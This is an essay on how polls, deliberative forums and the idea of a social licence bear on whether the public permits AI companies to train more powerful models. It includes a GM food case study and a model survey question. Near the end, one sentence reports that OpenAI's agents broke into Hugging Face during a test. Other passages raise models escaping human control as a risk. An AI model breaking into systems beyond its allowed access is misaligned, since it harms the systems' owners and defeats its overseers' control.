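In an earlier exercise with Meta, the Stanford lab asked people in several countries to consider how chatbots should behave. Some of their opinions changed substantially, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024). At first, people who had never used a chatbot were much less willing than users to let one be offensive. Such gaps generally narrowed during the deliberations because both groups moved towards each other. This suggests that some of the disagreement between users and non-users comes from what each group has heard or experienced, though people in a discussion group may also move towards each other simply to get along.

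In 2026, Stanford held a similar forum on AI agents with 503 people from the United States and India. Its partners included Meta, Microsoft and PayPal, according to *Stanford Leads Unprecedented Cross-Industry Forum to Shape the Future of AI Agents* (2026). Participants considered how agents should handle privacy and high-stakes decisions. These questions are useful to a company designing a product, but they assume the company will build it. A deliberative poll on whether to build more powerful models at all would have to cover the race with China, what safety tests can detect and the drawbacks of a pause, and learning about these could move opinion in either direction.

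Participants may also return to their old opinions once they go home. Fishkin's *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* describes a large deliberation experiment with a follow-up at the midterm elections a year later, to test whether the experience had influenced people's votes. A similar follow-up would be especially valuable for AI, because there is so much AI news in a year.

Britain's People's Panel on AI came closer to the subject of frontier models, but it had only 12 members. The Sortition Foundation chose them from the public by lottery to attend events held alongside the government's AI safety summit in November 2023. They also questioned experts about their hopes and fears and considered the outcome of the summit, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI* (2023). Connected by Data's *Involving the public in AI policymaking* (2024) reports that after four days they presented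 recommendations to government and industry, the first of which was for a global governing body.

The panel had only 12 members, so it can't show what share of Britons would agree with it. Its recommendations also don't show how much the members changed their minds, since some may have arrived wanting global rules. In YouGov's poll two weeks earlier, 78% of the public already supported a global watchdog for AI. The panel is mainly useful as evidence that ordinary people can follow the subject and agree on proposals. The setting may have influenced them, though, since the events they attended ran alongside a summit on safety. A panel that spent four days with start-up founders might have had different priorities.

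The University of Maryland's surveys give far more people a shorter form of deliberation. In 2025, 79% of respondents favoured compulsory tests of AI programs after reading five arguments on each side. The Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 78% support nationally and 71% to 85% across the competitive states and districts it surveyed. 80% of Americans also favoured a new federal agency to monitor AI and enforce regulation.

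The 2025 survey is good evidence that people still support testing after hearing the case against it. It can't show how many changed their minds, because respondents gave their opinions only after reading the arguments. Reading ten short arguments by oneself is also a much weaker test of people's opinions than a weekend of discussion, or an election campaign in which one side has far more money.

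## Trust in AI companies and use of their products

Most Americans and Britons have a poor opinion of AI companies, but about half the adults in each country use AI products. Trust and use are the closest polls come to measuring public permission, and their results conflict. Both are hard to measure because pollsters define "AI companies" and "using AI" in different ways.

### Businesses that use AI

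Gallup has asked Americans since 2023 whether they trust businesses to use AI responsibly. The share who trusted them "a lot" or "some" rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in May 2025, though only 3% chose "a lot" (Gallup, 2025). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share then fell to 27%, still higher than in 2023 and 2024. The four-point fall was probably real, because its margin of error is about 3 points after weighting if the latest survey was as large as the 2025 one, which had 3,007 respondents. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

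These results are weak evidence about the developers of frontier models. Nearly all businesses that use AI buy it from someone else, so a respondent may have been thinking of a bank with an irritating chatbot or an employer that lets software reject job applicants. The same limitation applies to YouGov's December 2025 finding that no business sector in Britain had a net positive score for trust in its use of AI.

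In a February 2026 survey, Pew Research Center asked how confident people were in US companies to "develop and use" AI responsibly, and 59% had little or no confidence. The question combined companies that develop AI with companies that use it, so someone who trusts OpenAI but not his health insurer would have had no good way to answer.

### The companies that build AI

In the September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* reports that 73% *believe* this, which is a stronger claim. Some of these respondents may still trust the companies reasonably well. For example, someone who trusted Dario Amodei might have concluded from his call for a slower pace that the industry wasn't doing enough.

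Fewer people mention distrust when polls list it alongside other concerns. In an October 2026 YouGov poll, 48% of Americans named lack of trust in AI companies as a concern about using AI, and 63% named data privacy and security, according to Search Engine Journal's *Your Audience Uses AI But Doesn’t Trust It* (2026).

In the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll, 82% of American voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. In 2026, CBS News found that Americans tended not to think AI companies would manage AI responsibly by themselves, though they wanted companies and government to share the responsibility. In ControlAI's January 2025 poll, only 9% of Britons trusted technology chief executives on regulation.

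Campaigners for stricter rules paid for the polls behind the 82% and 9% figures. Both questions were about regulation, and a person can trust a company's products without wanting it to write its own rules.

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,690 adults in which about twice as many people trusted the US government (30%) as trusted the frontier developer Anthropic (14%). Anthropic's low figure may be due as much to unfamiliarity as to distrust, since only 6% of the adults in Pew's survey said they ever used its chatbot, Claude, compared with 44% for ChatGPT.

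In the same poll, 43% thought the AI industry's own proposals for regulation were designed mainly to benefit the companies, 9% thought mainly to protect the public, 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% weren't sure. The poll came three months before the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. If opinion hadn't changed by then, many people would have suspected that the call was self-serving, even if they wanted a slowdown themselves.

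In a YouGov poll published in autumn 2026, 59% of British respondents had an unfavourable view of AI companies (Hale, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, 2026). *KI-Unternehmen* (etailment, 2026) lists the unfavourable shares for other industries: 64% for social media companies, 54% for energy suppliers, 52% for arms manufacturers, 50% for "big tech" and 49% for fast food. Tobacco and gambling companies did worst. People can view an industry unfavourably without wanting it closed down; those who dislike their energy supplier, for example, still want electricity.

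British opinion of AI companies may have been better in early 2025. YouGov's *How favourable or unfavourable do you feel about technology companies* (2025) asked 5,697 adults about companies that create AI models, and the six shares were 3%, 15%, 30%, 24%, 16% and 11%. If they run from very favourable to very unfavourable, followed by "don't know", 18% were favourable, 30% chose a middle answer and 40% were unfavourable. If YouGov left out the middle answer in 2026, that alone could account for much of the rise in the unfavourable share from 40% to 59%.

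People seem to think worse of AI companies than of technology companies in general. GlobeScan's *Why AI Companies Face Uneven Societal Trust across Markets* reports that technology and computer companies rank among the top five sectors for reputation in both Britain and the United States, while AI companies rank much lower. Google belongs to both groups, so someone who likes its search engine but dislikes "AI companies" may not have decided what they think of its frontier models.

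### Party and trust in government

Pew found that the share of Americans with little or no confidence in companies was 59% in both 2024 and 2026, but it rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats and fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans. Axios (2026) found a similar split in the reputations of individual companies. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, and the gap also widened for Nvidia and Meta.

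Attitudes to the president may explain much of this. The share of Democrats who lack confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose by 20 points over the same two years, to 74%, while the share of Republicans who do fell by 9 points, to 61%. Opinions of the companies may have followed opinions of the administration, which favours fast development. But in Gallup's surveys, the share of Republicans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026, the largest drop in any political group.

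People who distrust the companies often distrust the government too. Pew found that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Since 59% lacked confidence in companies, at least 26% lacked confidence in both. In a survey for Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, 42% trusted federal agencies to ensure that developers build AI with proper guardrails, the lowest share for any option, according to Axios' *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever, survey finds* (2025).

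### How many people use AI

Pew has the best figures on American use because it surveyed a probability panel and asked about chatbots specifically. In February 2026, 49% of adults said they used chatbots, up from 33% in the summer of 2024, though Pew changed the question slightly. The 49% included 24% who used them daily and 25% who used them several times a week or less. The share who had used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026. The most common uses of chatbots were searching for information (42% of adults) and doing tasks at work (38% of employed adults).

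Other pollsters report higher figures. YouGov's October 2026 poll found that 55% of Americans used AI tools at least weekly, more than the share in Pew's survey who used chatbots at all. In December 2025, YouGov found that 35% used AI at least weekly. Use probably grew during 2026, but "AI tools" covers more than chatbots, and opt-in panels probably include too many keen AI users.

A broader definition of AI use can include people who didn't intend to use it. Pew found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results, so at least 11% read these summaries without using a chatbot. Another 10% weren't sure whether they had read one.

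About half of Britons use AI every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, published in October 2026. The share was almost certainly lower in 2025. YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* reports that 26% used it weekly for personal reasons that year and 18% for work or study. Some people did both, so the total was between 26% and 44%.

A Tony Blair Institute survey with Ipsos in May and June 2025 found fewer users than YouGov did. In that survey, 19% of adults regularly used generative AI in their personal lives, and nearly half had not used it at work or at home in the past year. The institute chose a panel designed to include people who are rarely online, which could explain the difference.

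### Cutting back

Almost one in four Britons told Opinium in September 2026 that they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could threaten humanity. LBC reports that the vast majority of this group had cut back rather than stopped. About a third of people aged 18 to 34 had stopped or cut back.

If this is true, about a third of British AI users would have cut back or stopped, based on the usage figure in Verian's *Nearly seven in ten Britons use AI for at least one purpose*. A change that large would probably be visible in the companies' own usage records, but Opinium measured only what people reported. Few people count how often they open a chatbot, and respondents who feel uneasy about AI can express this by claiming to use it less.

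Opinium also asked people to explain their behaviour, which is harder than reporting it. Many Britons were already limiting their AI use before the September warnings. In a June 2026 Deltapoll survey of 2,055 adults, 42% said they deliberately limited how much AI they used, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026). The most common reasons were data privacy and security (29%) and a preference for working the way they already did (22%). Some of these people may later have told Opinium that the warnings were the cause.

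YouGov's October figure can't show whether people have cut back, because someone who used to open ChatGPT ten times a day and now opens it twice still counts as a weekly user. People's reports of how much they use AI are probably more reliable than their reports of how that use has changed, because they only have to remember roughly what they do now.

### Users and non-users

Frequent users of AI view it more favorably than other people do. In the Tony Blair Institute's survey, 26% of weekly users saw AI as a risk to society, compared with 56% of non-users. YouGov found a wider gap in the United States in October 2026.

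| How often Americans use AI | Positive effect on society | Negative effect on society |
|---|---|---|
| At least weekly | 52% | 22% |
| At least monthly, but not weekly | 25% | 42% |
| Less than monthly | 10% | 61% |
| Never | 6% | 75% |

In Britain, people who use AI more often also have a better opinion of AI companies. etailment reports that 76% of non-users had an unfavourable view of the companies, compared with 55% of people who used AI less than weekly and 52% of weekly users. Daily users were the only group in which more people were favourable (41%) than unfavourable. The article gives the unfavourable share among daily users as both 34% and 39%, so the gap was either 7 points or 2.

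Worry about AI varies much less with how often people use it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that half of all Americans and 48% of daily users described themselves as worried about AI in August 2026. In YouGov's October poll, 55% of Americans with at least one concern about using AI used it weekly, compared with 61% of those with none. That six-point gap could easily be chance, because only 11% of adults had no concerns.

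Pollsters have published less about whether users want less regulation, but Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll provides a minimum. In that poll, 74% of adults thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, and 51% had used AI tools to research a topic, according to Courthouse News' *AI usage rises across US despite concerns over data centers, job impacts*. Even if every other respondent wanted more regulation, the overlap would be

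74% + 51% − 100% = 25% of adults

That is about half of the people who had used AI for research. The true share was probably much higher, since it is very unlikely that everyone else wanted more regulation.

### Does using AI make people accept it?

People who already accept AI are more likely to use it, so the gap between users and non-users doesn't show that use changes anyone's mind. Suppose that 50 people out of 100 like AI and 50 don't, and that using it doesn't change their opinions. If 80% of the first group and 30% of the second use AI, there are 55 users, of whom 40 like it, and 45 non-users, of whom 10 like it. Then 73% of users and 22% of non-users like AI.

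The Tony Blair Institute tried to address part of this problem by using regression to control for age and other demographic differences. Weekly users were still 20% more likely to see AI as an opportunity for society. But this method can't control for how people felt about AI before they first tried it, which is the main alternative explanation.

The institute, which wants Britain to adopt AI faster, describes a "self-reinforcing spiral" in which trust leads to use and use leads to trust. Its survey supports the first claim better than the second. When the institute asked what kept people from using AI, the most common answer was a lack of trust in AI content, cited by 38%. YouGov has also suggested that familiarity may create trust. In its *Are British users open to seeing ads on generative AI platforms*, 59% of people who used AI more than six times a week trusted its output somewhat or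 completely, compared with 24% of those who used it less than once a week. But people who find the answers unreliable presumably use AI less, which would produce the same gap. These figures also measure trust in what a chatbot writes, which a person can have without trusting the company that built the chatbot.

In Britain, 69% of former AI users had an unfavourable view of AI companies, a larger share than among occasional users. This counts against the idea that familiarity with AI leads people to like the companies that make it. Former users may have stopped because they disliked AI when they tried it, or because they disliked the companies for some other reason.

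In Pew's survey, 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. But younger adults were also more likely to expect AI to affect them badly (37% of those under 30, compared with 28% of those aged 50 and over). The young people who use AI most may still be the more positive ones, and young people may worry more because they have more of their working lives ahead of them if AI takes jobs, so these figures don't prove that using AI puts young people off.

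Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science policy at University College London and a co-author of the King's College London report, argues that companies are wrong to assume that the people most familiar with a technology will like it most. YouGov's results contradict him, since daily users were the group most favourable to AI companies. His claim that even the heaviest users are ambivalent is better supported.

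Opinion of AI has not improved as millions more people have started using it, which suggests that use does not make people much more accepting. ChatGPT use more than doubled in the United States between 2023 and 2026, but 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in both years, according to Pew figures cited by Search Engine Journal. In Britain, ONS found that the share who disagreed that AI would benefit them rose from 14% in November 2023 to 27% in June 2026, while the share who agreed barely changed (38% and 36%).

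These national trends don't rule out a small positive effect of use on opinions, because alarming news may have offset it. The best way to separate the two effects would be to give a random half of a group of non-users free access and training, then compare the opinions of both halves some months later.

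## Do the polls show that the public has given or refused permission?

The pollsters quoted so far asked people about pace, rules, trust and use, but none asked outright whether AI companies may train more powerful models. Whether the answers can show permission depends on what counts as permission. The usual term for it, a "social licence to operate", comes from industries quite unlike AI.

### From mines to AI models

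Accounts of the term "social licence" usually begin with Jim Cooney, who handled public affairs for the mining company Placer Dome. According to *The social license to operate* (2019), he used it at a World Bank meeting in March 1997 to explain that a mine needs more than a legal licence from the government. People living near a mine could disrupt it, sometimes with help from international campaigners, even when the government backed the company. Opponents of mining now treat the licence as an inviolable principle, but Cooney says in *Reflections on the 20th anniversary of the term 'social licence'* that it began as the industry's own idea for managing political and social risks.

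Cooney popularised the term but did not coin it. Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, found that a Shell director used it in a speech in June 1996 as if his audience already knew it. A British inquiry into the future of companies had used "licence to operate" in the same sense since 1993. The inquiry's director, Mark Goyder, told Vanclay that he got the idea from a former managing director of BP, who said it was common in the extractive industries. The link with mining and oil is therefore probably right, though nobody knows who used the words first.

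The term "social licence" has two meanings, and arguments about AI often shift between them. Cooney used it in a practical sense, in which a company has a licence as long as the people around it don't impose costs it can't bear. Breakey (2023), in *The Social Licence to Operate*, explains that it has since become something like a moral requirement. In this sense, a company ought to have people's acceptance even if they can't stop it.

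Consultants were applying the idea of a social licence to AI by 2022. The consulting firm BCG argued that businesses must obtain society's "explicit approval" to use AI at scale, and an article in Fortune (2022) called for social contracts between companies that develop AI applications and the people affected. *Social Licence of Large Language Models* (Cordes et al., 2024) applied the idea to the technology behind chatbots. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) applied it to the companies that build frontier models and described their licence as "already under strain". A statement published by the Future of Life Institute calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientific agreement that it is safe.

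Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, talks about permission more than any other company leader. "If you're going to use energy, you better have social permission to use it," he told start-up founders, according to Storyboard18's *Satya Nadella says AI must prove its massive energy consumption is worth* (2025). He made the same point to the head of the publisher Axel Springer, according to Bureaucrats India's *Nadella says AI industry must earn ‘social permission’*. Windows Central's *Satya Nadella says Microsoft could lose "social permission" to burn electricity* (2026) quotes in full his warning at Davos in 2026 that the industry would quickly lose this permission if AI did not improve health, education and the economy.

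Nadella was talking about electricity, and later about jobs. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s Nadella turns on the AI giants he helped build* reports that he told the Wall Street Journal there is "no societal permission for an AI future that hollows out entire industries". He came closest to discussing dangerous models when he complained that companies can't say AI will end white-collar work and could be a weapon, then ask for all the power they want. That complaint also suits Microsoft's business, because it sells cheaper rivals to the leading models. His remarks are good evidence that a technology company thinks it can lose public acceptance, but he did not say that anyone needs permission to train a more dangerous model.

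Dario Amodei called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust", according to Fortune (2026). In August 2026, Sam Altman said that people should "deeply control the future", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). By October he was arguing that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. Austin (2026) replies in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected Altman to make that choice.

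### Has the public refused?

One can argue that the public has refused permission, because most people want slower AI development or stricter rules, and most distrust the companies. People who want an activity restricted and distrust those doing it have not accepted it.

The claims about opinion are well supported. Many polls with different sponsors have found majorities for slowing AI and for more regulation. Austin adds a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause. Public First found only 48% support for a pause in September, but the pause in the Journal's poll also covered building data centres, which are unpopular for other reasons, and its stated purpose was to put safeguards in place.

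It is harder to infer from these opinions that the public has refused permission, because people can want AI development slowed without wanting it stopped. CBS News found that very few Americans want AI stopped completely, and that Americans expect it to lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs. Distrust doesn't show refusal either, since many Britons dislike energy suppliers without denying them permission to sell electricity.

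Support for a pause comes closer to a refusal. People who want a pause "until" some condition is met are in effect refusing permission for now, even if they have agreed in principle. In the Opinium poll that LBC reported, apparently 55% of British adults wanted at least a pause, so they did not accept that the companies should carry on as they were. Better safeguards could presumably win most of them over, but that doesn't mean they had accepted the existing ones.

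About half of adults in each country therefore seem to reject AI development on its present terms. It would be an exaggeration to say that "the public" has refused those terms, but a much larger one to say that it has accepted them.

A second objection is that voters rank other issues far above AI. This hardly matters in the moral sense of a licence. If a householder refuses to let a neighbour park in her drive, the neighbour may not park there, however little thought she gave the matter. Voters' priorities matter a great deal in Cooney's practical sense, because people who won't protest, boycott or change their vote can't penalise a company. Breakey describes a cynical version of this view, on which a company doesn't need to hold a social licence, only to avoid demonstrably losing it. By that standard, AI companies had lost very little by late 2026 outside the places that turned away their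 data centres. People who live near data centres are AI's closest equivalent to a mine's neighbours, and IHRB's *AI backlash is brewing* (2026) reports that communities in a growing number of countries are organising against such projects.

The history of the term gives the refusal reading some support that its critics overlook. Goyder wrote in 1993 that a community dissatisfied with what business does may decide to regulate it. On his account, a company whose licence is weakening should expect demand for regulation, which is the most consistent finding in the American and British polls. Breakey adds that when an industry has plausibly lost its licence, a democratic government is morally obliged to respond, at least by looking harder at the industry's standards and performance. That duty falls on governments and is much weaker than a duty on companies to stop.

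### Has the public given permission by using AI?

About half of American and British adults use AI regularly, and very few base their vote on it. One argument is that people have accepted a business if they keep buying its product and don't punish the politicians who allow it.

Permission for one activity doesn't extend to another, however. Someone who asks ChatGPT to draft a letter has accepted, at most, that OpenAI runs the model that drafts it. Customers don't normally agree to everything a seller does with their money, so paying for a subscription isn't agreeing to the next model, even if users could easily find out that subscriptions fund it. People who buy petrol, for example, haven't agreed to drilling in a national park. Public First found that many British adults didn't know that the leading companies aim to build a superintelligence, and the same may be true of many users.

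A more basic problem is that nobody can opt out of a risk that falls on everyone. A worried user can cancel her subscription, but if a model escapes human control, she faces the same danger as everyone else, including people who have never used AI. Use is good evidence that people accept a product, because those who don't can stop buying it, but it is very little evidence that they accept a risk they would bear either way.

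Silence is also weak evidence of permission. Vanclay writes that obvious protest shows a company has no social licence, but that a lack of protest doesn't show it has one. People may stay quiet because they approve, haven't heard about the issue, or don't expect anyone to listen.

The better version of this argument relies on elections. Governments decide whether to allow airports and nuclear power stations. Citizens elect those governments, but they don't vote on each project and can't opt out of its risks. The American and British governments allow companies to train frontier models, so perhaps the public has given permission through its representatives.

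This would be a good argument if the governments had made such a decision, but in practice the companies decide whether to go ahead. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models but can't block a release, and the American accord of September 2026 is voluntary. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes the general problem as private actors exercising authority over the public "without recognizable authorization". Its argument doesn't depend on AI being unsafe, since even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy. In Britain the appeal to elections may even backfire, because Labour won in 2024 after promising a law on frontier models and hasn't passed one.

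### Can a poll record permission at all?

Both arguments depend on a poll being able to detect permission. Philosophers, writing mostly about sexual consent, disagree about whether consent is only a state of mind (the Mental View) or also requires a person to do something (the Behavioural View). Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, hold that consent is just an attitude and can exist even if nobody communicates it. Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, argues that consent always requires public behaviour, and that when the stakes are high this behaviour must be communication. He considers a failure to protest too ambiguous to count.

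Alexander, Hurd and Westen give an example that is surprisingly close to polling. Jane wants Jim to come to her pool party and asks Ken to invite him. Ken instead tells Jim that he isn't welcome, and Jim comes anyway. In their view, Jim had Jane's consent, although it never reached him. Dougherty replies that Jane did express her decision in public, by telling Ken, and that his account doesn't require communication for low-stakes matters such as a party invitation.

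Like Jane, poll respondents have told a third party what they think, and the pollster passes it on to newspapers, perhaps in a distorted form. Dougherty could accept that as enough for something as minor as a party. But the stakes of training a model that might kill people are about as high as they get, so he would presumably want the people at risk to communicate with the company.

Random sampling makes the difficulty worse. A pollster can estimate a whole country's attitudes from 1,000 people because everyone else has attitudes too, whether or not anyone asks. But a sample can't act for everyone else. If 1,000 randomly chosen Americans signed a contract, the rest of the country would not have signed it. On the Behavioural View, then, no ordinary poll could give permission, however well the pollster worded it.

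Polls could provide more evidence about consent under the Mental View, but the existing ones provide little. Dougherty lists several attitudes that the view's defenders have taken to be consent, such as acquiescing in something, intending to make no complaint about it, or deciding that it is "ok with me". Pollsters have asked about other things. Someone can think that AI is moving too fast without intending to complain, or expect great benefits from AI and still object that nobody asked them.

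The natural reply is that a social licence was never consent in this sense. Breakey says the most widely used definition is the ongoing acceptance of an organisation's operations by the people with a stake in them, and mining companies always judged that acceptance from what people thought and did. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Corporate Social License and Community Consent*, companies are rarely willing to equate a social licence with a community's consent, which is a stricter standard because people would need critical information and time to assess it. Carnegie Council's *Corporate Social License and Community Consent* adds that many companies fear giving a small group a veto.

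This reply is partly right. Polls can't establish consent, but they can be evidence of whether a company has a licence, and a company that claims one should be able to point to widespread acceptance somewhere. The evidence is much thinner than in mining, though, because people who live beside a mine have seen the trucks, drunk the water and perhaps met the manager, while someone who answers a poll question about superintelligence may have read nothing else on the subject.

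Vanclay goes further and says that a social licence is a metaphor that nobody should try to measure, and that it changes over time. His first point seems too strict, because if people can withdraw their acceptance, a survey should detect some trace of that. His second point applies directly to the polls of September 2026, which came during a few weeks of alarming news.

If the public has neither given nor refused permission, whether companies may go ahead depends on which rule applies. Medicine and sex require a person's consent first, but in ordinary business nobody needs the public's permission to sell a new phone. The AI companies would like the business rule to apply to them. However, the heads of three of them signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, so they are badly placed to argue that their next model is an ordinary product. If that warning is even roughly right,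 the lack of a clear answer from the public counts against going ahead without some form of authorisation.

Even if the public gave permission, it wouldn't be decisive on its own. Breakey reports an argument by the philosopher Tim Dare that community acceptance is only one of several factors in deciding whether a practice should be approved. Communities can be misinformed, selfish or swayed by a few loud people. A badly informed public could accept a reckless project or reject a harmless one.

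### Whose permission?

Breakey notes that even for a mine, which has neighbours, it is unclear whose acceptance counts. Residents worry about their water, while campaigners elsewhere worry about the environment in general. He also asks how widespread acceptance must be when some families need the jobs and others want to protect the land.

Everyone would bear a risk of human extinction, but Americans and Britons make up only about 5% of the world's population. They can't accept that risk for the other 95%, any more than one street could accept a chemical plant on behalf of a town. People in other countries may not share their views, either. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, the preference for safety over innovation was weakest in China and India.

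The American and British publics also differ in how far their governments could enforce a refusal. Congress could stop OpenAI from training a model. Parliament could restrict Google DeepMind's work in London or ban a product from sale in Britain, but it cannot control what OpenAI does in California. If the British public refused permission, it would still face nearly the same risk.

Even if these problems disappeared and 51% of the world accepted the risk, it isn't obvious that they could accept it for the other 49%. Where consent matters most, a majority can't give it on someone else's behalf. For example, a patient's relatives can't outvote her about her own operation. Yet democracies regularly impose risks on minorities through speed limits, air pollution rules and flight paths. Requiring unanimity would let any one of eight billion people block a project, and blocking it can also harm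 people, such as patients who die waiting for a drug that AI would have helped to find.

Extinction differs from these other risks because a majority could not change its mind afterwards. A government can close a flight path and compensate the people who lived under it, but nobody could reverse or compensate for an extinction. That is a reason to require far more than a bare majority, as the United States does for constitutional amendments, which need two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. But a demanding threshold makes refusal the default, which is fair only if waiting does less harm than the risk it avoids. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10% will think it obviously does, while someone who puts it at one in a million will not. Whether to require such a large majority therefore depends on the size of the risk, which a poll can't settle.

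### Genetically modified food in Britain

In one well-documented British case, public opposition kept a legal product off the shelves. In the 1990s, the government's advisory committee on new foods approved a paste made from genetically modified (GM) tomatoes, its former chairman recalled in Times Higher Education's *'Frankenstein' foods*. Sainsbury's and Safeway sold it in clearly labelled cans next to ordinary tomato purée, for about 18% less, according to The Conversation. By the time the shops needed to reorder, GM food had become controversial, and they dropped the paste.

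The supermarkets then turned against GM ingredients in general, which the government did not welcome. The frozen-food chain Iceland moved early, and its technical manager said officials had told the company that its policy would damage the national interest (Farmers Weekly, *Iceland non-GM stance anti-British*, 1999). Tesco, the largest chain, and the manufacturer Unilever followed in late April 1999, hours after a cabinet minister had defended GM food, according to The Independent. With Tesco's decision, all the major British chains had policies that favoured GM-free ingredients (Farmers Weekly's *Food giants join GM ban*, 1999, lists Tesco as the latest to join). That December, supermarkets were saying they would keep GM ingredients off the shelf until consumer attitudes changed, while government-backed farm trials continued (Houchin, *Supermarkets raise resistance to GMproduce*, 1999).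 Just over four years later, still no British supermarket used GM ingredients in its own-label products (FoodNavigator, *UK supermarkets to stay GM-free*, 2004).

Tesco had acted on a survey in which only one in four shoppers wanted GM products removed. In Farmers Weekly's *Now Big Guns say No to GM* (1999), a Tesco director said that the great majority wanted choice. Marks & Spencer told a House of Lords inquiry that its customers had demanded the removal of GM products, then admitted under questioning that only a rather small percentage had done so. Even fewer customers actively wanted GM food, though. Tesco's director said that shoppers saw no new benefit in the products, so a supermarket that kept them risked losing a quarter of its customers and had almost nothing to gain.

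So GM food lost its licence, in Cooney's practical sense, without a majority against it. A minority that cared was enough because other shoppers were indifferent and retailers had an easy alternative. To predict whether an industry will keep its licence, it may be less useful to know the size of a poll majority than to know who stands between the industry and the public, as retailers did here, and what they have to lose.

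The end of the GM story also makes it hard to infer permission from behaviour. Supermarkets had also refused to sell poultry and pork from animals raised on GM feed, and a poll reported by Just Food found that 67% of the public favoured banning GM from animal feed. Asda dropped its restriction on eggs and poultry in 2010, Morrisons followed in 2012, and by 2013 every large chain except Waitrose had done the same. A writer in The Conversation noticed no reaction from shoppers and concluded that the public had lost interest. He may be right, but many shoppers probably did not know what the chickens had eaten. He mentions a shopkeeper who sold GM soya oil without knowing it.

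Developers of frontier models sell directly to the public and to businesses, so no retailer like Tesco can stop selling a model because a quarter of shoppers object. The models are also far more popular than GM tomato purée ever was. Much of the danger comes before a model is on sale. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which no customer boycott could have prevented.

Some organisations stand between developers and the public, but most have different incentives from a supermarket's. Cloud companies such as Microsoft rent out computers and earn more when developers train more, and investors want growth. Local councils can refuse a data centre, though the company can usually build it elsewhere.

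The government, as a buyer of AI models, may be the closest equivalent to a supermarket. Frazier proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would spend three months learning about AI and then serve for two years. They would choose three "constitutions", the documents that set out the values a model should follow, and the federal government would buy only models trained on one of them. Companies could ignore the council and lose the contracts, much as food manufacturers could keep using GM soya and lose Tesco as a customer. But the council would decide only how models should behave, not whether companies should build more powerful ones.

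### Asking for permission

A pollster who wanted to measure permission would have to name the activity and the companies, describe what might go right and wrong, and explain who decides now. The answer options would have to be about what the companies *may* do, since people can dislike something and still think others are entitled to do it. An outsider should be able to check any condition in those options. "Until it is safe" fails that test because the companies could announce that they had met it.

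A question might read:

> Some companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, plan to train AI models more capable than any today. Such models might speed up medical research and economic growth. They might also help criminals carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Some experts think the models could escape human control and kill very large numbers of people, while others think this is extremely unlikely. The law currently lets the companies decide for themselves whether to go ahead. Which of these is closest to your view?
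>
> - The companies may decide for themselves whether to go ahead.
> - They may go ahead only if an independent body with the power to stop them agrees each time.
> - They may not go ahead for now, even if such a body agrees.
> - They may never go ahead.
> - I would leave this decision to elected politicians.
> - Not sure.

A random half of the sample should see the benefits and dangers, and the first four answers, in reverse order, so that the order favours neither side. The pollster should then ask whether respondents had heard of these plans before, and whether they would accept the result if most people disagreed with them. The pollster should also interview the same people again some months later and ask the question in as many countries as possible. On Dougherty's view, the answers would still not be an act of consent, but they would at least measure the attitude that matters on the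 Mental View and the acceptance that a social licence is supposed to consist of.

Companies and their critics could selectively describe the answers to even a good question. Suppose that 15% chose the first answer, 45% the second, 20% the third and 5% the fourth, with 5% leaving it to politicians and 10% unsure. The companies could say that 60% would let them go ahead, while their critics could say that 70% reject the present arrangement. Both claims would be true, but only 15% would have accepted what the companies were doing before there was an independent body with the power to stop them.
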